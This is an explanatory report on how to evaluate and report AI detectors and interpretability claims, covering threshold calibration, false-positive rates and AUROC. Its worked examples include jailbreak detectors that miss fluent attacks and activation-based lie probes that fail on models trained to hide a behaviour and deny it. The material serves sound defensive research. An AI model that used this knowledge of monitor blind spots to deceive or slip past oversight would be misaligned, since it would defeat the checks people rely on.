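# Reporting Standards for Evaluations of AI Detectors and Interpretability Claims

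## What are AI detectors and interpretability claims, and how are they scored?

An AI detector is a program that classifies a text, a prompt or a snapshot of a language model's internal state, for example as "machine-written", "jailbreak attempt" or "lie". An interpretability claim is a statement about what something inside a model represents or does, such as that a certain pattern in its internal numbers stands for deception. Results for both are usually reported as a percentage or a decimal, and people act on these figures. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) describes how the machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran a commercial detector over every submission to one of its tracks in 2026 and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review.

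### From score to verdict

Nearly all detectors give each item a score, which should be higher the more likely the item is to have the property in question. They then flag every item whose score exceeds a threshold. People usually choose the threshold using a separate batch of data, and the choice of that batch can matter as much as the detector.

Nakajima and Mizuno, for example, built their own detectors of AI-written text. They had 23 versions of large language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published before ChatGPT existed. They then trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model with 125 million parameters, to tell the originals from the rewrites. Each detector gives an abstract a score and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of human-written abstracts from a pool of 30,925 papers that were not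 used in training any detector. When detectors were tested on rewrites by the same version they had trained on, they caught 99.9% of them for the median version. A detector whose training rewrites came only from Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the study.

Commercial products may return more than two answers. Version 3.3.2 of Pangram, the product that NeurIPS used, labels a text as fully AI-generated, AI-assisted or fully human-written. Nakajima and Mizuno counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram called it fully human-written, which is the rule most favorable to the product. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated ideas in long texts, tests the later Pangram 4, which returns fractions. It counts a text as AI if the AI fraction plus half the AI-assisted fraction is at least 0.5. Both rules are defensible, but the detection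 rates they produce measure different quantities.

A jailbreak detector screens for prompts worded to get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of near-gibberish to the request, so a crude detector can flag prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested such a detector with a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users. In tests with Llama-2, it caught every prompt in one family of gibberish-suffix attacks, but an average of 17% across twelve families of attack, since many jailbreaks are written in fluent English.

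The third example looks at neither prompt nor text. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, test several lie detectors, one of which uses a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). It works like this:

1. The model processes statements of fact, some under instructions to be honest and some under instructions to deceive.
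2. A small classifier learns to tell the two sets of activations apart at one layer.
3. For a new reply, the classifier scores each token, and the mean is the score of the reply.
4. The threshold is the value that flags 1% of the model's replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions where lying should be rare.

A reply that scores above the threshold counts as a lie. The procedure is appealing because it can flag a reply that does not look suspicious.

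### One table of counts

Suppose a detector of AI-written text judges 1,000 texts by people and 200 by a language model, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| AI-written | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 10 / 1,000, or 1%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, here 150 / 200, or 75%. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so doubling the number of human-written texts with more of the same kind would not change either rate.

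Accuracy pools both rows of the table: the detector was right about 990 + 150 of 1,200 texts, which is 95%. But a detector that never flags anything would be right about all 1,000 human-written texts and so have an accuracy of 83%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the TPR and one minus the FPR. It is (75% + 99%) / 2 = 87% for the detector in the table and (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50% for the one that never flags anything, which is also the expected score from tossing a coin.

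*An Evaluation Protocol for Subtype-Specific Breast Cancer Event Prediction* points out, in a medical setting, that balanced accuracy loses information because it combines two classes into one number. A detector that caught all 200 AI-written texts but wrongly flagged 260 of the 1,000 human authors would also score 87%, with too many false accusations for any university to use it.

These measures all describe an operating point, the FPR and TPR at one stated threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen AI-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*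 (2026), a test of detectors on Kazakh, reports an AUROC of 0.292 for one public detector, so it tended to rank human writing as more machine-like than machine writing. As released, the detector flagged 81.4% of the human passages.

The table above narrows the range of possible AUROCs but doesn't give an exact value. There are 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 pairs of one AI-written and one human-written text. In 148,500 of them (150 × 990), the detector flagged only the AI-written text, so it ranked the pair correctly. In 500 (50 × 10), it flagged only the human-written text, so it ranked the pair incorrectly. In the remaining 51,000, both texts fell on the same side of the threshold, so their ranking can't be determined from the table. The AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.74 to nearly 1.

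The reverse inference, from a high AUROC to a high detection rate at few false positives, is just as unreliable and causes more trouble in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, includes a deception detector with an AUROC of 0.979. It catches 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a threshold with 2% false positives, but only 18.9% at 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues found a more extreme gap with a jailbreak detector on Llama-3. For one family of attacks, its AUROC was 0.918, but it caught one prompt in 500 at a threshold aimed at 5% false positives.

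The detector ranked the attacks well yet caught few of them because they scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top few per cent, where a strict threshold sits. A small change in the threshold can then greatly change how many attacks are caught. With the same detector on Llama-2, letting the FPR rise from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection of that attack family from 11% to 100%. AUROC is a fair way to compare how well two scores rank, but a poor guide to how a detector will perform in use.

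Reporting both balanced accuracy and AUROC can show whether a detector's scores or its threshold failed. Cooney and colleagues tested the activation-based lie detector first on models instructed to lie, then on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known behaviour, in this case a hidden one that the model denies. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, almost chance, while AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The scores still carried some information about lying, but the threshold was in the wrong place to separate lies from honest responses.

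### What interpretability claims are about

One layer's activations for one token can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Interpretability researchers look for structure in that space, and they often work with three kinds of object.

A probe is a small classifier that learns from activations, like the one in the lie detector above. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes about the simplest version, which subtracts the average activation over honest examples from the average over deceptive ones to get a direction in activation space. A new activation's score is its projection onto that direction, or how far it lies along it. Setting a threshold on the score turns the probe into a detector.

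A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, and they increasingly use a language model to do this. The name is a hypothesis, and the feature may be inactive on some examples of the concept it is named for.

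A circuit is a set of model components and connections thought to carry out a particular behaviour. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) explains the usual way of finding one, activation patching. Researchers run the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour and store the activations. They then run it on an altered prompt that does not produce the behaviour, insert one component's stored activation into this second run, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. Components that restore much of the behaviour become candidates for the circuit. The choice of metric can change which components look important.

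The claim "This probe catches 75% of lies at a 1% FPR" is about inputs and verdicts, so a table of counts can settle it for the examples in the table. The same table can't settle whether "This direction represents deception", which is a claim about the model, because the deceptive examples may differ from the honest ones in some other way. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list high-stakes vocabulary, villainous personas, role-play and negative sentiment as likely differences. A probe that detected villainous personas instead of deception would score well on a test set in which only the villains lie.

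*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a single universal direction for deception exists. Across four models, probes limited to one direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions exceeded 0.90. Deception was therefore detectable in that data, even though the claim of a single deception direction failed. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that 70.6% of the variance in their probes' performance came from the choice of prompts used to produce the training examples. This makes it harder to interpret a probe's direction as a fact about the model rather than about the training set.

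A claim about a mechanism could be true even if a detector based on it were useless. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites Arditi and colleagues (2024), who showed that a single direction can mediate a model's refusals. This is a causal claim about the network, and it would hold even if the direction made a mediocre detector. Gupta and colleagues conclude more generally that claims about behaviour, practical impact and causal mechanism each need their own kind of support.

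### A good experiment and a good report of one

A good report lets readers find out what the researchers did. It is easy to write one about an experiment whose design can't answer its question, or to report a well-designed experiment badly.

*Humanized but Still True?* (2026), a study of tools that disguise AI-written text, set its detectors' thresholds on the same 92 human-written texts that it used to evaluate them. This is a weak test of how the detectors would perform in deployment. But the paper discloses the overlap, warns that the resulting figures do not describe deployable performance, and bases its main conclusions on AUROC, so readers can judge how much to trust its results.

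Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described a sensible procedure for setting their lie detector's threshold and reported a TPR of at least 96% at a 1% FPR. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the method, they could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold on the scores of individual tokens instead of the mean score of each reply. When they set the threshold as the paper described, the TPR was 73.2%. The discrepancy came to light because the original team had published its code.

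Medicine has dealt with this distinction for longer. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, argue that checklists for reporting medical research are meant to guide authors, and that completing one does not make a study sound. Complete reporting lets readers judge whether it is. They quote the statistician Douglas Altman, who held that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

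For detectors and interpretability claims, four practices do most of that work:

- Separate data for the threshold. If the report does not state where the threshold came from, a reader cannot judge whether the false-positive rate would hold for any items other than the ones in the test.
- Denominators. "0.02% false positives" could rest on almost anything, whereas Nakajima and Mizuno state that Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts, and without such counts a reader cannot judge how firm a rate is or what it is a rate of.
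- The model and conditions behind each figure. A reader who lacks them cannot judge whether the result applies to the system at hand, and systems change quickly: Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, just after Nakajima and Mizuno had finished testing it.
- Logs of the inputs, settings, code version, raw outputs and scores of every run. Without them a reader cannot judge whether the published number came out of the published procedure.

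## Why must a decision threshold be fitted on separate data?

A threshold chosen by looking at a set of scores tends to fit those scores slightly better than new ones. If the same scores are used for the evaluation, the published error rates will be too low. Researchers avoid this by choosing the threshold on items that have no other role in the study.

### Four sets of data

Building and testing a detector takes four steps, and each needs its own data. *IdeaLens*, the paper on detecting AI-generated ideas, divides about a million web documents among them:

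| Set | Purpose | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the detector to score documents | 842,301 |
| Model selection | Choose between versions of the detector | 29,975 |
| Calibration | Fix the threshold | 80,000, all labelled human-written |
| Evaluation | Measure the finished detector | 48,869 |

A decision threshold must be fitted on documents that weren't used to train the detector. Because the detector has already adapted to its training set, it usually gives lower scores to human-written documents from that set than to new ones. A threshold fitted on the training documents would therefore be too low for new documents, and the detector would flag more human writing as AI-generated than intended.

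Fitting the threshold on model-selection data causes a subtler version of the same problem. *IdeaLens* compared versions of its detector saved at different points in training to find the one with the highest average TPR at FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. A version can come out best partly because it happens to give low scores to the human-written documents in that set. A threshold fitted on the same documents would then tend to be too low, and the detector would flag more new human-written documents than intended.

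Two sets can also overlap without sharing a document, for instance if one contains an article and the other a machine rewrite of it. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, test their detector of machine-written web posts on RAID, a public benchmark of human and machine text, and keep their sets disjoint by source article. For their lie detectors, Cooney and colleagues similarly use 3,000 tuning samples and roughly 5,000 evaluation samples that share no trivia questions and draw on separate pools of prompts for inducing honesty or lying.

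### The quantile rule

The usual way to set a threshold is to pick a target FPR, written α, and take the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of negative calibration items, meaning items without the property. With 1,000 human-written texts and a target of 1%, it works like this:

1. Score all 1,000 texts with the finished detector.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Make the tenth-highest score the threshold.
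4. From then on, flag any text that scores higher.

The rule uses no positive items, so nobody needs to guess in advance which language models or attacks the detector will face. Harmless or human-written examples are also usually easier to collect than positive ones.

A detector's "probabilities" don't come with a known false-positive rate, even at the seemingly simple threshold of 50%. *IdeaLens* trained two detectors from the same base model on the same documents and labels, one reading outlines and the other the full text. To flag 1% of the calibration documents, the outline detector needed a threshold of 86.3% on its probability of AI authorship, while the full-text detector needed 39.5%. A 50% threshold would have given the outline detector more than 1% false positives and the full-text detector less.

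Small differences in how people apply the rule can also change the results. Cui and colleagues used a search procedure from RAID that starts at the average human score and stops at the first threshold that meets the target. They applied it to two scores that rank documents identically, and the recall (another name for the TPR) was 49.3% for one and 50.5% for the other. Another detector in their comparison gave several calibration documents the same score at the threshold, so its FPR on the calibration set was 0.13% instead of 0.1%. A report should name the exact rule or, better, include the code.

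### How the evaluation set flatters a threshold

If researchers apply the quantile rule to the human-written texts in the evaluation set, the detector will flag 1% of those texts regardless of its quality. The "1% FPR" in their report therefore follows from how they chose the threshold and is not evidence that the rate would hold for other texts. The reported TPR is a real measurement, but at a threshold whose true FPR is unknown.

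Picking the threshold that performs best on the evaluation set is worse, because it inflates the performance figure itself:

1. At each possible threshold, the measured balanced accuracy is the true value plus some luck, good or bad, from the particular texts in the set.
2. The threshold with the highest measured value is likely to be one where the luck was good.
3. The report gives that value, luck included.
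4. On new texts the luck disappears, while the threshold stays where it was.

Let A(t) be the true balanced accuracy at threshold t, Â(t) the measured value, and t* the threshold with the highest measured value. The average of Â(t*) over many possible evaluation sets is at least as high as the maximum of A(t), because the maximum of several noisy measurements is on average no lower than the maximum of the true values. A(t*) can't be higher than the maximum of A(t), so the reported figure, Â(t*), is on average at least as high as the chosen threshold's true balanced accuracy.

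Choosing a threshold on the same texts used to measure accuracy can make even a useless detector look better than chance. If a detector gives random scores to ten human-written and ten AI-written texts, its true balanced accuracy is 0.5 at every threshold. But when the best threshold is chosen for each sample, the measured balanced accuracy averages 0.62 across all possible rankings of the 20 texts. With 100 texts of each kind, the average is still 0.54.

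Medical researchers have measured this bias in diagnostic tests. Many tests return a number, such as a blood concentration, and studies often choose the cut-off that best separates sick from healthy patients in their own sample. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff*, simulated such studies with different sample sizes, score distributions and proportions of sick patients. For each simulated study, they chose the cut-off with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). Sensitivity is the TPR and specificity is one minus the FPR, so this is the same as maximizing balanced accuracy. They compared the apparent accuracy with the true values.

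When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, the estimates were about 90% in studies with 40 patients and 86% in studies with 200. In the smaller studies, the false positive rate therefore appeared to be about 10% when it was actually 16%. For a given sample size, the shape of the score distribution made little difference.

Resampling data from real patients gives similar results to simulation, which might be unrealistic. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* drew samples from a large database of people who had completed a depression questionnaire. In samples of 100, choosing the best cut-off overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The bias was 4.9 points in samples of 200, 2.2 in samples of 500 and 1.8 in samples of 1,000. Specificity hardly changed, probably because most people in such samples do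 not have depression, so specificity is estimated from more people than sensitivity and is less affected by chance.

The cut-offs were even less stable than the accuracy figures. *Data driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates* (2021) drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes from a database of 13,255 people who had taken a postnatal depression questionnaire. In samples of 100 people, the "optimal" cut-off ranged from 5 points to 17. Two teams following the same procedure could therefore recommend quite different cut-offs, each supported by its own data.

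### How large the calibration set must be

Using separate data removes the bias, but a threshold fitted on a small calibration set may still be far from the right value. Suppose a calibration set has 100 human-written texts and the threshold is their highest score. Assume the scores are independent and come from the same continuous distribution as those of future human texts.

If one new human text is added, any of the 101 texts is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new one scores higher than the other 100 is 1/101. The expected FPR is therefore 0.99%, which looks like a good match for a 1% target.

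This is an average over all the calibration sets that the researchers might have drawn, though, and they have only one. Call the true FPR of their threshold p. For p to be greater than some value x, none of the 100 calibration texts can have a score in the top x of the distribution. Each text avoids that region with probability 1 − x, so:

P(p > x) = (1 − x)^100

Solving (1 − x)^100 = 0.05 gives x = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, which is three times the FPR the researchers intended. In one calibration set out of 20, the true FPR will be even higher than 3%.

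The same argument works for other ranks. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n scores, p is greater than x exactly when fewer than k of the n scores are in the top x. The number of scores in that region follows a binomial distribution, so:

P(p > x) = Σ (from j = 0 to k − 1) C(n, j) x^j (1 − x)^(n − j)

This makes p a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) variable, with mean k / (n + 1). For 1,000 texts the matching rank is the tenth-highest score. The expected FPR is again about 1%, but the upper limit falls to about 1.6%. For a target of 1%, the formula gives:

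| Calibration texts | Threshold | Range that holds the true FPR 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest score | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 0.84% to 1.17% |
| 80,000 | 800th highest | 0.94% to 1.06% |

Errors in the other direction matter too, since a threshold that is even slightly too strict can make a good detector look weak.

The formula also assumes that the texts are independent. A thousand posts by 50 people contain less information than a thousand posts by a thousand people, so with only 50 people the true ranges would be wider than the formula gives.

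The most important number is the expected count of calibration items above the threshold, which is the size of the set times the target. *IdeaLens* sets a threshold only if this count is at least 25 false positives. By the formula above, that keeps the true FPR within roughly 35% of the target nine times out of ten. The 80,000 calibration documents therefore allow targets down to 0.03%. The team also sets separate thresholds for each of eight formats, such as news articles and personal blogs. Each format has 10,000 calibration documents, so the lowest target there is 0.25%, and the paper gives no per-format results at 0.1%.

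One weakness of this calibration set is that it excludes human texts that Pangram wrongly flags, because its "human-written" labels come from Pangram. Other detectors may find those texts hard as well.

Cui and colleagues aim for a much stricter 0.1% with a smaller set of 3,000 human texts. That leaves an expected three texts above the threshold, and the formula gives an upper limit of 0.21%, about twice the target. They also check every detector on another 7,521 human texts, which they call a guard set. NormDetect flagged eight of them, almost exactly 0.1%. Fast-DetectGPT, an established rival, flagged 21, or 0.28%. Some of that excess may be bad luck in the calibration set, because a couple of unusual texts can move the threshold noticeably when so few are above it.

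Even 7,521 texts are too few to verify an FPR of 0.1% for each type of post. If a detector flags none of the 1,000 guard texts from one section of the benchmark, such as news, its true FPR in that section could be as high as 0.30%. Cui and colleagues instead require the upper limit on the FPR in each section to be at most 1%, which 1,000 texts can test.

Fitting a threshold on too few texts can stop a detector from flagging anything. One method in the same comparison sets a separate threshold for each range of text lengths and guarantees an average FPR no higher than the target. For a target of 0.1%, it needs at least 999 human texts per range, because even a threshold set at the highest of n human scores has an expected FPR of 1/(n + 1). At the method's default setting, most ranges had fewer texts than that, so it never flagged anything in them.

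### The threshold must fit the score that decides

A large, separate calibration set won't help if researchers calibrate the wrong quantity. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' lie detector set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the pooled scores of individual calibration tokens, instead of the 99th percentile of the replies' mean scores. Correcting this lowered the detector's TPR by over 20 percentage points on a set of role-playing scenarios.

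They remark that one might not have expected such a difference to matter much. But the original paper had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as using another layer, could greatly change how many lies the detector caught.

A toy example shows why the unit matters. Suppose the calibration set has 100 harmless replies:

- 95 are long, with 200 tokens each. Their token scores range from 0 to 0.3 and average 0.15.
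- 5 are short, with 10 tokens each. All the tokens in a reply have the same score, which is 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 or 0.7.

To flag one reply in 100, the threshold has to be between 0.65 and 0.7. If we pool the tokens instead, the top 1% of the 19,050 tokens is about 190 tokens. Only 50 of these come from short replies and the other 140 come from long ones, so the threshold ends up just under 0.3. All five short replies have means above that, so the real false positive rate is 5% instead of 1%.

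The mistake makes the detector look better at catching lies than it is. If 18 of 20 lies have a mean score above 0.3 but only 12 score above 0.7, the pooled threshold of 0.3 gives a TPR of 90%, while the correct threshold of 0.7 gives 60%. Both would appear in the report as "TPR at 1% FPR".

Pooling can also push the threshold too high. If every reply has a few tokens with extreme scores, those tokens set the 99th percentile of the pool, but averaging smooths them away, so hardly any reply reaches the threshold. In the real case, the TPR fell after the correction, so the pooled threshold was lower than the corrected one and must have flagged more than 1% of the calibration replies. Counting the flagged replies would have revealed the problem.

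The same thing can happen when a screen combines several detectors into one verdict. Nakajima and Mizuno calibrated each of their 23 detectors to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, then flagged an abstract if any detector did. Together the detectors flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts in the evaluation data, compared with the roughly 21% expected if their false flags had been independent. Calibrating the 23 detectors as one screen reduced false flags to around 1%. The median TPR across the 23 model versions was still 99.3%, but the screen now missed one in six rewrites by the newest model, up from 1.4%.

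### Reading a threshold off the evaluation data

Looking up a threshold in the evaluation data can be reasonable because it lets detectors be compared at the same realized FPR. Two detectors with the same nominal FPR may have different realized FPRs, and comparing their TPRs then favors the one that flags more human texts. At a nominal FPR of 0.1%, Fast-DetectGPT caught 60.3% of machine-written texts and NormDetect caught 55.5%, but Fast-DetectGPT also flagged more than twice as many human texts in the guard set.

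Cui and colleagues therefore lowered NormDetect's threshold until it too flagged 21 guard texts. It then caught 61.2%, and the 0.8-point difference was too small to distinguish from zero. They call this a diagnostic and write that the threshold "is not an operating point of either detector".

That label seems right to me. The comparison is fairer than the nominal one, but nobody could have set this threshold without first seeing the guard texts.

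The distinction matters less when the evaluation set is large. A threshold set to give a 1% FPR on 10,000 human texts will usually have a true FPR between 0.84% and 1.17%, which few readers would object to calling 1%. The distinction matters a lot with only a few hundred texts or a target FPR of 0.1%.

It also matters which detectors the selection favors. Cui and colleagues ran several rival detectors on both the original text and a cleaned-up version, and reported the higher detection rate. This is also selection on evaluation data, but it raises the rivals' scores, so it can't explain NormDetect's lead over them.

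### When there is too little data to split

A million web pages are easy to split four ways, but *Humanized but Still True?* used only 92 human-written texts. Using half of them for calibration would have made both the threshold and the error rates less reliable. Leeflang and colleagues concede that reliable estimates need large samples with any method.

Often, though, the positive items are scarce, and calibration doesn't need them. Nakajima and Mizuno, for example, calibrated on abstracts they didn't need to rewrite. Researchers can also adopt an existing threshold, as *IdeaLens* does for rival detectors that come with one. They can then use all their own data for evaluation, although the threshold may not suit those data.

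If the same items must do both jobs, cross-fitting keeps the jobs apart:

1. Divide the items into, say, five parts.
2. Fit the threshold on four parts and apply it to the fifth.
3. Repeat until each part has had its turn as the test.
4. Add up the errors from all five rounds.

Cross-validation splits the data into parts and tests each part with a threshold set on the others, so every item is used for both setting and testing, but never for the same threshold. If the detector also trains on these items, it has to be retrained from scratch in each round. Cui and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation on their training data to choose the weight of a learned classifier in NormDetect's score. They discard any weight that gives more than 0.5% false positives in any part, then keep the one with the highest average TPR. Leave-one-out cross-validation, one of three remedies that Leeflang and colleagues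 tried, treats each item as its own part.

The drawback is that cross-fitting tests five slightly different thresholds, while the deployed detector uses a sixth, usually fitted on all the data. A report should therefore describe the result as an estimate of how well the procedure works.

Repeating a random split several times shows how much a result depends on which items fall in each part. Nakajima and Mizuno used ten splits, each with 791 human-written abstracts for evaluation. The detector they trained on all 23 model versions flagged an average of 0.8% of these abstracts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, against a target of 1%. Chance variation in a count of about six abstracts would produce nearly all of that spread, so there is no sign that the threshold was off. However, the splits all draw on the same papers, so their agreement is little evidence of how the threshold would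 perform on papers from another journal.

NormDetect's lead over its main baseline was slightly smaller on new splits of the data. It caught 5.0 percentage points more machine text than the baseline on the original split, and 3.2 and 4.7 points more on two redrawn ones. The researchers had studied the weaknesses of earlier methods on the same 600 machine-written texts that they used for the headline result, so part of the original lead may reflect choices that happened to suit those texts. Three splits are too few to be sure, but NormDetect kept its lead in all of them.

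Another approach is to assume a shape for the distribution of scores and calculate the threshold from it. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* applies extreme value theory, the statistics of rare high values, to antibody tests, with target FPRs of 5% and 0.5%. It still sets the thresholds on one dataset and applies them to another. Such methods can make better use of a small number of negatives, but Leeflang and colleagues found that their more robust methods did worse when the underlying assumptions failed. A strict threshold depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where a small dataset provides the least evidence for checking the assumed shape.

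None of these methods can establish a very low FPR from a small sample. Without assumptions about the shape of the score distribution, a team needs 299 independent negative items to be 95% confident that the true FPR is at most 1%, even with the threshold at the highest score, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. A team with 92 human-written texts could set the threshold at the ninth-highest score and claim an FPR of about 10%, with an upper limit of about 15%.

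## Does a threshold keep its false-alarm rate on new data?

A threshold keeps its false-positive rate only on data that resemble the calibration set. The quantile rule sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the calibration population scores above it. In another population, the false-positive rate is the share that scores above the same threshold, which the fitting procedure does not control.

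The formal condition is exchangeability, meaning a new negative item is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration items. A university that calibrates on journal abstracts and then screens student essays breaks this condition, no matter how many abstracts it uses.

Even a modest difference between populations can raise the FPR well above its target, and the relative increase is larger for stricter thresholds. Suppose the scores of human texts follow a normal distribution, and the texts in the new population score half a standard deviation higher on average. A threshold fitted for a 5% FPR then gives 12.6%, one fitted for 1% gives 3.4%, and one fitted for 0.1% gives 0.48%, nearly five times the target.

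The only way to know whether a threshold keeps its false-positive rate (FPR) on new data is to measure the realized FPR on negative items from the population where the detector will be used. If a report gives only the nominal FPR, readers know the rate only for the calibration set.

### Curated prompts and real ones

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how badly this goes wrong for jailbreak detectors. Four of their detectors read a model's internals:

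- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious, and scores how unusual the pattern is.
- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for activation patterns related to refusal.
- A linear probe learns to separate MTK's harmless reference prompts from its malicious ones.

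The fifth is the perplexity filter described earlier, used as a baseline. The team ran all five on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

They first set each threshold to flag 5% of Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, using 200 prompts. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users. These are the realized FPRs:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
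|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Chance will make a threshold fitted on 200 prompts miss its target somewhat, but it should rarely push the rate above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 rates are higher than that. When the team calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with Dolly, so calibration set size doesn't explain the gap. WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, gave rates above 5% in 19 of 20 cases. Some of its "harmless" prompts could be disguised attacks, which would inflate the measured FPR, but removing prompts with explicit jailbreak markers changed little.

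Part of the cause is that MTK and the linear probe use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. They therefore score new Dolly prompts as especially harmless, which makes the threshold too low for other prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity filter has no reference prompts and its FPR was also more than twice the target on every model.

A threshold that is too low also inflates the detection rate. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families with the Dolly threshold. Refitting the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts lowered the realized FPR to 5.4% and average detection to 57.0%. A paper that tested only on Dolly could have reported the 96.5% as "TPR at 5% FPR", and its calculations would have been correct.

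A threshold can also be too strict on new data, as HiddenDetect's Dolly threshold was on Mistral. It flagged 2.6% of real users' prompts and 3.7% of attacks. Recalibration raised attack detection to 9.4%, which is still poor.

### Short texts

Text length can change the false-alarm rate as much as the source of the text does. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) studies detectors that average a score over a passage's tokens. Averages over fewer tokens vary more, so a short human-written passage is more likely to get an extreme score.

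Suppose the threshold is z standard deviations above the human average for passages of 200 tokens. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so for passages of n tokens the same threshold is only z√(n/200) standard deviations above the average. If the average itself stays put and scores are roughly normal, then:

FPR(n) = 1 − Φ(z√(n/200))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a nominal FPR of 5%. The formula gives 12% at 100 tokens, 21% at 50 and 36% at 10.

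Janga and Zhan then set real thresholds on 200-token passages, again for a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, and applied them to shorter passages. Binoculars compares the perplexity of a text under two related language models. The log-likelihood detector uses the average log-probability that the language model GPT-2 gives to each token.

| Tokens | Binoculars FPR | Log-likelihood FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% |
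| 20 | 24.0% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 21.9% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Binoculars roughly follows the formula because its average score for human text is the same at every length. The log-likelihood detector does the opposite because its average score for human text falls from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10. This drop probably occurs because the model has little context for predicting the first few words. It makes short texts look less machine-like, so the detector wrongly flags few human texts but misses more machine text. No single safety margin for short texts can correct both detectors.

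Some of this drift, including the odd rise for Binoculars between 50 and 100 tokens, could come from a change in the mix of sources rather than from length. The passages came from Wikipedia, Amazon reviews and AG News, a collection of news articles, in equal numbers at every length but the longest. Few of the news articles have 200 tokens, so news made up only 2.5% of the passages used to set the thresholds. False-alarm rates differ greatly between sources. At 50 tokens, a log-likelihood threshold fitted on all three flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news, against 4.9% overall.

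### Non-native writers

The best-known failure of this kind affects people writing in a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors classified the American essays almost perfectly but flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, and all seven flagged 18. Those 18 had lower perplexity than the others, which suggests that the detectors were flagging essays for their limited range of expression.

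*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, replied that it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Turnitin is describing its own product, but its account fits the evidence that short texts are harder to classify.

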